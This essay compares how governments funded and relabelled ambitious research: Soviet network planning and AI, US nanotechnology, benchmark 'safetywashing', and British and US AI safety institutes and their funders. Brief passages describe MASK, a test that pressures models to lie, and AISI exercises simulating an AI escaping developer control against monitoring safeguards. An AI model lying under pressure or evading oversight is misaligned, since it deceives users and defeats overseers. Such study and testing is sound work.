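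### Glushkov's plan for the economy

In 1959 Kitov proposed a national computer network to serve the civilian economy as well as the armed forces. Military officials rejected it, reportedly because they did not want to share their computers with civilian planners, and Kitov lost his post. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962.

Soviet planners set output targets and allocated materials using reports that moved slowly from the factories up through the ministries. Glushkov wanted to connect about 20,000 local computer centres to some 200 regional ones and a main centre in Moscow. Factories would enter their own data, and planners would use computer models to predict shortages and adjust the plan. The state would still make the decisions, without market prices. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* adds that Glushkov hoped for electronic money.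 He estimated the cost at 20 billion roubles or more over 15 years and expected savings five times as large.

Suppose a tractor factory needed 1,000 tonnes of steel a year but asked for 1,300, in case deliveries were late. With paper records, the planners could hardly prove that the order was inflated. With Glushkov's network, they could compare the factory's orders with its stocks and output and cut the extra 300 tonnes. This would help the economy if deliveries became reliable, but the manager would lose his reserve, and the ministry above him would lose some of its power to bargain over supplies.

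The central agencies had more to lose. The Central Statistical Administration collected Soviet economic data and the State Planning Committee wrote the plan, and both feared the network would reduce their influence, according to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*. Some liberal economists also disliked the network because it would have given Moscow more control, and they wanted to give factory managers more freedom.

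#### Death by revision

Glushkov's team finished a draft in 1964. No one in authority rejected it outright, but the government gave it to the Central Statistical Administration, which took about two years to revise it. The State Planning Committee then opposed the revised version. Meanwhile, economists at the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow asked the Defence Ministry to open the network it was building to civilian use. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for and the institute got nothing, so if they cooperated, neither would get any. The institute, which managed to link only two computers, gave up on building a network and worked on mathematical models of the economy.

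Soviet leaders became interested again in the late 1960s, when they heard about ARPANET, the computer network that the American defence research agency was building. On 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented his plan to the Politburo. Neither Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, nor Aleksei Kosygin, the prime minister, attended. According to the BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016), Vasily Garbuzov, the finance minister, said computers could already switch the lights in hen houses on and off, and there was no need for a national network. He reportedly feared the network would strengthen the statistical administration and weaken his own ministry.

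The Politburo left the project "neither fully rejected nor approved", according to Peters's book on the network, as quoted in Danny Reviews' *How Not to Network a Nation*. The 1971 party congress endorsed only more computer systems for managing individual enterprises and ministries.

During the 1970s each Soviet ministry built its own computer system, incompatible with the others. Gerovitch writes in Nautilus that about 4 billion documents a year circulated in the Soviet economy in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. A 200-fold increase is hard to believe, and the two counts may have defined a document differently. But he also reports that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron, so the computers had evidently done little to simplify administration.

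#### Gerovitch and Peters on the failure

Gerovitch attributes the failure to the threat that reforming economic management posed to people in power. The reform would have taken decisions away from officials at every level, and those same officials had to approve it. He wrote in a 2008 article on the network, quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), that the cyberneticians wanted to reform the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined". Officials kept the computers and used them to preserve the existing hierarchy.

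In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters puts more weight on competition between institutions. In his account, the Americans built ARPANET with well-managed state subsidies and cooperation between researchers, while Soviet ministries and institutes fought each other with no one to impose rules. He thinks the Soviet administration had "too much, not too little flexibility". A minister could bargain, delay and appeal to friends, so no decision was quite final.

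Both explanations describe officials protecting their own organisations, but they differ on whether a powerful sponsor could have saved the network. If Peters is right, a sponsor who could overrule the ministries might have got it built, as the sponsors of the bomb had done for nuclear research. On Gerovitch's account, the same sponsor would probably have got a network that left the power structure unchanged. Peters's account seems to explain better why the project drifted for so long, and Gerovitch's why only separate systems for each ministry survived.

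Glushkov's network is hard to compare with the American ARPANET, which began as a way for research groups to share computers and gave finance ministers no reason to fear it. Glushkov was trying to change who ran an economy. His network might have failed even if the ministries had welcomed it, because the country was short of computers and factories had good reasons to enter false data.

### The AI council of 1987

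Soviet researchers could officially use the name "artificial intelligence" from 1973, when the Academy set up a council on it within its committee on systems analysis. A section within Berg's cybernetics council followed in 1974. Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general and specialist in automatic control, headed both. Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* shows how much the meaning of the name depended on what Pospelov and his colleagues wanted it to cover.

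Soviet advocates of AI presented it as a way to manage complicated systems such as oil fields and, eventually, the national economy. This connected AI to the old promise of cybernetics, but it also meant excluding much research that people elsewhere would have called AI. They classed Kaissa, the Soviet program that had won the computer chess world championship, as operations research because it searched through moves without imitating a human player. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion, was trying to write a program that did imitate a human player. This fitted their idea of AI much better, although he never got it to work fully.

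They also left out Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who were working out mathematically when a machine that learns from examples will do well on new ones. Researchers around the world later regarded this work as fundamental to machine learning. The two men had another place to work, since the cybernetics council had a separate section for adaptive systems. But an official who used the AI council as a guide to the field would have missed some of the most important Soviet research in it.

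In 1986 Pospelov asked the Academy's leaders for a full AI council, while assuring them that there was no such thing as AI "in the literal sense of the word" and never would be. Soviet philosophers and most Soviet computer scientists denied that a machine could think, so it made political sense that he asked for money for useful tools. He estimated that 250 people worked on AI in the Soviet Union, compared with perhaps several thousand in the United States, and warned that the country was falling further behind in computers.

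The Academy established the council in 1987 and placed it under its computing division, outside cybernetics. It also made AI research a high priority and recommended reopening closed departments of computational linguistics. A Soviet association for AI followed in 1989. The country broke up two years later, too soon to tell whether the council would have helped the field. But the council's creation shows that by the 1980s an ambitious group of researchers saw more advantage in leaving cybernetics than in staying under its name.

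### Nanotechnology without assemblers

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed building machines the size of large molecules, which he called assemblers. An assembler would position reactive molecules precisely, building a product a few atoms at a time. Assemblers could make almost any stable structure, including more assemblers. Drexler called this molecular manufacturing, and he warned that self-copying machines might get out of control. The book made nanotechnology famous. In 1992 he published a technical version with calculations and testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore.

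President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from about $270 million that year to $464 million in 2001, and the total since then has passed $40 billion. Officials defined the field mainly by size, as work on matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, where materials can have unusual properties. Chemists making catalysts from tiny particles therefore qualified, as did engineers shrinking transistors, and many of them had done such work for years under other names. Drexler's assemblers were also the right size, but the agencies gave almost no money to research on them.

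#### The dispute with Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was both the initiative's best-known scientific supporter and the best-known critic of assemblers. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he made two objections to them. The first, which he called the problem of fat fingers, was that an assembler's "fingers" would not fit. A chemical reaction depends on the positions of perhaps a dozen nearby atoms, so the assembler would need a finger to control each one, and the fingers would themselves be made of atoms. The second was that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

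Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, already make molecules reliably without gripping every atom. In an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water and guide reactions by positioning whole molecules. Smalley thought this ignored how real chemistry works. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-copying robots.

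Drexler had the better argument about fingers, because the ribosome is a working counterexample to Smalley's claim that every atom needs its own finger. Smalley had a good point about the range of products an assembler could make, since no one had built a dry assembler or anything close to one. Calculations could not settle whether a dry assembler was practical, and experiments would have needed funding.

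Smalley was also doing boundary-work. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had argued in a widely read article that self-copying machines might be too dangerous to develop. Researchers and companies with a new source of public money had good reason to distance themselves from that prospect. This helps explain why a dispute about chemical reactions became so bitter, though it doesn't make Smalley's chemistry wrong.

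#### The study Congress requested

Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law that authorised $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. The House of Representatives had wanted the law to require a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, but the final text required a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead. In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as they do when a crystal forms. Chemists already knew this was possible, so a committee that read the wording narrowly could have avoided Drexler's question.

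The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered Drexler's question in its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*. Its committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the manufacturing systems he proposed might become. It recommended funding researchers who could run experiments connected to the theory. That was a reasonable answer, and kinder to Drexler than Smalley had been, but Congress had not set aside money for the experiments. In 2008 a British research council gave Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, about £1.7 million for some of them.

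Drexler's agenda faced less organised resistance than Glushkov's. No ministry would have lost its powers to an assembler, and Drexler could publish, testify and raise private money. American agencies left his proposal out mainly because they preferred research with nearer results and most of the chemists they consulted thought he was wrong. The Politburo at least had to hear Glushkov before it put him off. A broad definition of nanotechnology let American officials say truthfully that they were funding the field generously, while the idea that had made it famous got almost nothing.

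### Measuring relabelling in AI safety

AI safety research is open to the same kind of relabelling, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more useful. A company that trains a model to follow instructions better can describe the result as progress in alignment or as a better product. A government that funds alignment research and gets only a better product has subsidised something the company would have done anyway.

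*Safetywashing* (2024) proposed a way to detect this. The researchers collected the scores of dozens of language models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one score for general capability using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models. This score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between models. The researchers then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general capability.

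They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Suppose a safety test ranks five models in the same order as their capability scores, except that the last two are swapped. The correlation is 0.9, so the safety test adds little information about these models beyond their capability scores.

Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. Other safety tests were much less correlated with it, including some tests of bias and of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. More capable models looked more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Scores on many of the benchmarks also rose with the amount of computing used in training, so a company could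 get a better safety score just by building a larger model.

The researchers recommended defining AI safety as a set of goals that measurement can separate from general capability. This definition would help funders, who could ask applicants how their proposed benchmark correlates with capability before paying for better scores on it. The question is easy to answer because many models' scores are public.

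A high correlation across models between benchmark scores and general capability doesn't prove that a particular piece of research is worthless. Suppose a new training method raises a model's score on TruthfulQA from 60 to 80 per cent and leaves its general capability unchanged. The method has improved what the benchmark measures, even if larger models also tend to score higher. A funder should therefore also compare the same model with and without the method. Nor does a low correlation show that a benchmark measures anything, since one that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found many of them poorly defined, so this problem may arise in practice.

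Requiring safety research, by definition, to be separate from capability work is also open to a fair objection, because some dangers may shrink as models improve. For instance, a better medical chatbot may make fewer mistakes. Work on these mistakes protects patients whether or not it counts as safety research. The better argument for leaving it out of a safety budget is that companies already have a commercial reason to do it.

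In 2025 some of the same researchers published MASK, a benchmark designed to avoid the problem with TruthfulQA, which rewards a model for knowing facts as well as for stating them honestly. MASK first establishes what a model believes by asking it neutrally, then gives it a reason to lie and checks whether it contradicts itself. Larger models knew more facts but were not more honest. This supports the original argument by showing that a test can separate a safety property from capability when designed to. It doesn't show that the 2024 correlations still hold. Those came from models that companies have since replaced, and newer models are better at recognising tests.

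The method also can't detect relabelling in research that has no benchmark, such as much of interpretability, so a funder has to read those proposals. Governments can change labels too, as Britain and the United States did when they renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. Researchers who now describe the same tests as security work are doing roughly what the geneticists did. An official who counts grants by title would see one field shrinking and another growing when the research had hardly changed.

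## Britain's public programme of AI safety research

Britain's AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began as a taskforce meant to help Britain build and adopt large AI models as well as make them safe. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set aside £100 million for it in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair in June. Hogarth, a technology investor, had just published an essay calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI", and under him the taskforce concentrated on safety. People who worried about advanced AI therefore gained control of money the government had already promised, without first having to persuade the Treasury that their field deserved it.

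Sunak's backing helped the taskforce. It reported to him as well as to the technology secretary, and his summit at Bletchley Park gave it a deadline. At the summit in November, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), and several leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Henry de Zoete, then advising Sunak on AI, played a key role in setting up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

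The AI Safety Institute (AISI) recruited most of its senior researchers from the field. Its staff page in early 2025, *AISI Team*, listed Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, as chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, a research director, had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and two other research directors came from Oxford. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he had taken his first government job because coordination over AI was important and under-resourced.

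These appointments gave the government people who could test a model, which few civil servants could do. As a result, ministers also took advice from people who already thought the research worthwhile. Sunak's government hired people from the field and let them start work, whereas the Science Research Council had asked an outsider, Lighthill, for an opinion.

### Surviving two changes of prime minister

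The AI Security Institute kept its support after Labour won the general election of July 2024, despite its close association with Sunak. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, and a government needs people who can test those models to enforce such rules. In October 2024 the institute, then still called the AI Safety Institute, offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" safety, the study of how AI affects the systems it becomes part of, such as hospitals or financial markets.

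AISI's leaders also moved into posts close to ministers. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, chose Leung as his AI adviser. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that she would divide her time between Downing Street and AISI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the institute, promoted AISI's founding director, Oliver Ilott, to lead its work on AI. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

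AISI's chief technology officer also advised the prime minister, so the institute had someone to appeal to, unlike Soviet geneticists in 1948. That probably protected it more than any published result did. But an adviser who helps run an institute can hardly give neutral advice about its budget.

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer on 20 July 2026 and broke up DSIT the same week. University leaders feared that research would become an afterthought in government, according to Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the department had only just recovered from the disruption of being set up and that another reorganisation would bring uncertainty and loss of focus. The government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery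 of Government changes*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ, and in August de Zoete came back as director.

Ministers founded AISI without an Act of Parliament, which let them rename and move it quickly and would let a hostile prime minister close it just as quickly.

### From safety to security

The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, DSIT said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. Ministers also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, the clearest case of the government dropping a subject.

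Days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement on AI, and critics saw the new name as another retreat from safety. The timing partly supports them, but Labour had been using the language of security before President Trump took office. In November 2024, ministers announced a laboratory to study AI's effects on national security, with AISI as one of its partners (Markson, 2024, *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*). Britain also renamed its institute about four months before the United States renamed its own.

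Three weeks after it was renamed, AISI opened a £5 million Challenge Fund. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* presents the fund as a way to build public trust, speed up the adoption of AI and boost growth. The fund covered misuse and the protection of critical infrastructure, which any security ministry might support. It also covered human oversight, meaning controls that let people monitor an AI system and intervene while it works on its own. Safety researchers had been studying such controls for years. According to DSIT (2025), AISI gave priority to ideas that would not go ahead without its support.

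Irving describes the institute's research in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote in 2026 as he prepared to leave. AISI's staff try to break developers' defences against threats that developers agree on, such as people seeking help with biological weapons. Experts disagree much more about whether an AI system might escape its developers' control. No developer had defences against this when the institute began studying it, so AISI's staff played a game in which one team simulated the safeguards and another attacked them. Irving reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring like that simulated in the game, though he doesn't claim that AISI's work was the reason.

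Some research on harm to ordinary users also continued. In June 2026 the AI Security Institute published a benchmark that tests whether AI systems say they are AI when people ask, covering speech and text in five languages. The same month, it issued a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security", which still used the word "safety" from the institute's former name.

Britain narrowed its support for AI safety research in 2025 if the field includes work on bias, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold. Under the narrower definition that many developers use, Britain increased its support after the renaming. That summer, alignment research got its own fund, although it might have been the part of the field that officials found hardest to describe as security.

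### Settlements, annual budgets and credits

Press reports about AISI often list different kinds of funding together. In the table, a settlement is money the government promises for several years, and credits are a company's own products, which it promises to supply free.

| Date | Sum | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100m | Government cash to start the taskforce |
| March 2025 | £5m | Government grants to outside researchers |
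| June 2025 | £240m | Government settlement for AISI |
| Each year | about £66m | AISI's annual budget |
| July 2025 to early 2026 | £27m | Pooled fund for alignment research, from governments, companies and charities |
| October 2026 | £120m | Additional government cash for AISI |
| October 2026 | £100m | Government cash for the AI Biosecurity Lab |
| October 2026 | up to £200m | Company commitments to the same lab, mostly credits |

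Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million comes from the government's spending review of June 2025. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* (2025) sets out research budgets for the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, and The London Weekly's *£55 billion research boost to power Britain’s next wave of breakthroughs* lists AISI's £240 million among them. That would average £60 million a year. An opinion column in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, puts the annual budget at about £66 million and mentions the £240 million in the same sentence, but the two figures probably refer mostly to the same money.

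On 24 October 2026, four days before a budget, the government announced a package of AI spending that included another £120 million for AISI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes the government as arguing that Britain will gain economically from AI only if infrastructure and businesses can withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. The additional money would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 per cent if spread over three years, or almost triple it for one year if spent all at once.

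HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as support for British AI companies, growth in every part of the country and protection from threats. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the total at £600 million. Eastern Eye lists £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures and £130 million for cyber defence. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, adds 120 million for a fund that backs British AI companies and 23 million for an institute that will study AI's economic effects. Together with the sums for AISI and the lab, these items come to £558 million, excluding any company credits. AISI receives about a fifth of the package, and most of the rest pays for using AI or defending against it.

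#### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the new laboratory is backed by "up to £300mn of government funding and company commitments". Only £100 million of this is public money. OpenAI promises £100 million in computing and credits for using its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access to models and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that applies AI to biology, will contribute expertise and tools. The lab will be an independent non-profit, and the government hopes philanthropists will also fund it.

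The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both would help as much against a natural strain of influenza as against a pathogen that a terrorist had designed with a chatbot. The lab's work limits one kind of harm that AI might do, but it does not make any AI system behave better. A minister can almost double the government's figure for October 2026 by counting the lab as AI safety research, though a sceptical researcher could reasonably leave it out.

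The company commitments are also hard to compare with cash. In a hypothetical case, if a company charges £1 million for a year's use of a model and spends £300,000 on the chips and electricity, a gift of £1 million in credits costs it £300,000. If the lab would otherwise have bought only £500,000 worth, the gift is worth about half its stated value to the lab. The lab also cannot use credits to pay a virologist. The promised "trusted access" may be more valuable, because companies train their public models to refuse many questions about dangerous biology, including some that biosecurity researchers need answered.

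### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to pay outside researchers for alignment work. It began with just over £15 million from partners including UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, and ARIA, a public agency for high-risk research that also runs its own Safeguarded AI programme. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the charity Schmidt Sciences and some smaller funds also joined.

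Two founding partners were Canadian: the Canadian AI Safety Institute (AISI's counterpart) and CIFAR, a Toronto research organisation that manages outside research for the Canadian institute. Their support let Canada back alignment research without setting up its own selection process, but left much of the choice to a British institute.

In early 2026 the total reached £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. New partners included Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and OpenAI, which gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that it wants to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading laboratories.

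AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, the usability of the results and the ability of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets and explain how their research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers examined the full proposals, and a moderation board considered them before AISI announced 60 awards. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, and far more were rejected at the first stage than after expert review.

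The awards cover subjects including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. AISI describes three of them in detail.

LawZero, a Canadian non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. It records where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can distinguish facts from opinions. One component then proposes explanations and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to pursue its own goals as little as possible. Bengio also leads the International AI Safety Report. The field is so small that it is hard to find reviewers who have no connection with the applicants.

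Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested people to behave as the designer wants. In a sealed auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for instance, nobody gains by bidding less than they think the item is worth. Bergemann and Morris want similar rules for AI systems. They are also studying what becomes possible when a developer can make a system forget. Unlike a human consultant, an AI adviser could read a company's secret formula, report whether it was worth buying, and then lose all memory of it.

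At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training to reduce its errors. An ordinary optimiser works roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction. It settles in a valley, but researchers can't easily predict which one. Silverstein and a colleague designed an optimiser without friction, so the ball keeps moving, and they can calculate how likely it is to be in each part of the landscape. If this works for large models, developers might be able to steer training away from models that behave badly.

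AISI says the Stanford researchers will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance, both of which any AI company would want. Funding the project seems reasonable because its stated aim is greater predictability, but a reviewer should judge the results on predictability and ignore any gain in speed.

The pooled fund has a clear advantage over direct company grants because AISI runs the selection, even though OpenAI and Anthropic pay into the fund. A company that disliked a line of research would have to persuade AISI's staff or the board to reject it, or leave the fund, which others would notice.

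### Resolution and its $160 million

In June 2026 several members of the team that ran the Alignment Project helped to found a non-profit called Resolution, originally named Sequent. Irving, who had become AISI's chief scientist, leads it. Resolution's launch statement describes him as still holding that post, while *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an interview from later that year, describes him as AISI's former chief scientist. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco area, and would continue to advise the institute. He is therefore an outside adviser to AISI, and Resolution is not part of the British state.

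Resolution is looking for ways to justify confidence in an AI system before anyone trains it. One possibility is a proof that a method, given enough training and data, makes unsafe behaviour acceptably rare. The founders concede that such proofs will rest on assumptions that real models don't strictly meet, and that every one of their approaches could fail. They plan to have AI models do much of the mathematics and many of the experiments.

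The following month, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a foundation known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive calling it the foundation's biggest grant for technical AI safety. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. By the summer, Resolution had merged with Timaeus, an alignment research group, and had almost 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*.

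One foundation promised a new organisation $160 million, or about £119 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. That is almost exactly what the British government added to AISI's budget three months later, and more than four times the funding of the whole Alignment Project. AISI lost people who had built its alignment programme, though money alone does not explain this, since Irving had personal reasons to move. The Alignment Project continues, but Resolution acknowledges that experienced researchers are scarce and that its own recruitment may make the shortage worse.

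When Irving left DeepMind, he thought most technical safety research belonged inside companies, where researchers have the best access to models. He now thinks he was wrong, because company researchers tend to choose from the same narrow set of approaches. He adds that some of AISI's work is good because the state does it, and some because talented people do it independently. An independent non-profit could do that second kind of work equally well.

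### Dependence on companies and one group of donors

Private funding for AI safety research is highly concentrated. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. The foundation expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Some of these grants last several years, so the totals are not annual spending. Even so, if Coefficient Giving cut its 2026 total by a tenth, the field would lose a sum larger than AISI's annual budget.

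The same foundation is giving over $70 million to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. A typical grant needs the active approval of only one person besides the official who assessed it. The foundation once approved $10 million for a mathematician's new institute 12 days after first talking to him. This speed is useful in a field that changes every few months. But if a few grant officers misjudge which research matters, the error can affect researchers, investigators and forecasters at once, and no other private donor has been giving enough to correct it.

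The donors' wealth also raises a question about independence. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that the stake was worth an estimated $500 million in November 2025, and that the couple had moved it into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go to philanthropy. Tuna says this should dispel any perception of a conflict of interest. The move removes the prospect of personal profit, but the money available for grants can still rise with Anthropic's value.

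Some people also move between the companies and the government. Matt Clifford advised Starmer on AI until the summer of 2025 and now leads Anthropic's international affairs. Reid quotes him praising the government's foresight in creating the Biosecurity Lab, to which Anthropic is contributing. There is no sign of impropriety, but ministers who want an independent opinion of Anthropic will find that many of the best-informed people have worked for it or its competitors.

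#### What the state could not supply alone

AISI's annual budget would not pay for training even one leading model, so it needs access to companies' models, ideally before release. It has obtained that access largely by agreement, and a company that disliked its findings could become slower to cooperate. AISI's best protection is that the companies gain something from its tests. The UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026) points out that only the state has classified intelligence, while industry has the speed and the engineers. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model, and its staff can compare what such a model does with what intelligence agencies know about real attackers.

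The case for relying on companies is weaker for computing, because the 2025 spending review funded a twentyfold expansion of Britain's public computing for AI research. Public computers can run published models and support much of the mathematical and interpretability work, but not run models that companies keep on their own servers. Researchers will still need credits and access from companies to study the newest systems.

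The evidence on salaries is mixed. AISI attracted senior people from OpenAI and DeepMind on government pay, partly by offering influence. The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026) offers "direct lines to No. 10". Resolution pays much more than universities and charities usually do, though it doesn't try to match the shares AI companies give their staff. The state can evidently hire some excellent researchers, but it would struggle to hire enough for a large alignment programme.

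Private philanthropy doesn't make researchers independent of the companies either. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company because they "might need to yell" if they found that alignment was too hard. Yet they plan to automate their research with the companies' models, and they expect that developers may refuse to share the newest ones with outsiders whose security is poor. A government institute with links to GCHQ is better placed to get those models than a young charity. Company money also seems safer when it is given through AISI's panels than when it is given directly, because the researcher does not have to please the donor.

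If AI companies lost value, much of the private money expected for AI safety research would never arrive. Resolution expects a large inflow from the OpenAI Foundation and from Anthropic's stock market listing, and *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the next wave of philanthropy depends on two listings. AISI's government funding does not depend on share prices, which is a good reason for the state to keep paying for alignment research even while private donors can pay more.

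## The United States government and AI safety research since 2023

President Biden's administration founded the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) without a vote in Congress. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI, an instruction to federal agencies that a later president can withdraw. He required developers of the largest future models to report their safety tests to the government, and told NIST, the federal standards agency, to write testing guidelines. Two days later the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that her department would set up the institute inside NIST.

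The institute had little money and could not compel companies to cooperate. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in March 2024, less than a tenth of what Britain had set aside for its taskforce. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their models. In November, the institute and its British counterpart published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a timeline in the EA Crux Project, an anonymous wiki. The House Science Committee's leaders had questioned NIST's plans for research grants in December 2023 but had not opposed the institute.

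### Repeal of the 2023 order

In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party called Biden's order dangerous and promised to repeal it. The party offered AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing" instead (quoted in The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the duty to report safety tests. Three days later he told his advisers to write a new plan for AI within 180 days.

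Repealing the order did not abolish the US AISI, because Raimondo had set it up under her department's own authority, and the institute kept working. Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would now decide whether to keep, change or close it. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February.

### New instructions to research partners

NIST also ran a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that worked with the institute on ways to measure AI safety. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised research agreement. The old version listed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted from them. The new version omitted all three and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias", for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness. The Republican platform had also used the phrase "human flourishing", which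 suggests that political appointees influenced the wording.

NIST stopped encouraging members to look for discrimination by race, gender, age or wealth, or to develop ways of tracing where images and text came from. Researchers who studied bias therefore lost official support for their subject, while those who tested models for dangerous capabilities could continue the same work under a different description.

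The change had little direct effect on anyone's income, because a federal agency can't pay outside partners under this type of agreement, and they contribute their own staff and equipment. But a university that wanted federal grants for other work could reasonably conclude that "AI safety" had become a risky phrase to use in an application.

In May 2026 NIST removed the word "safety" from the consortium's name too. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six groups that will do its work. One covers risks and impacts, another the bias and limitations of generative tools, and a third chemical and biological security. Much of the old agenda therefore remained. The amount of research involved is hard to judge because the consortium, which had grown to about 280 members, had not published any record of its meetings or results.

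### CAISI and the AI Action Plan

On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," his department wrote in the announcement, as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The same announcement gave the centre mostly national security work: assessing foreign AI systems and coordinating with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The centre would also write AI security guidelines and make voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, an organisation that follows science policy.

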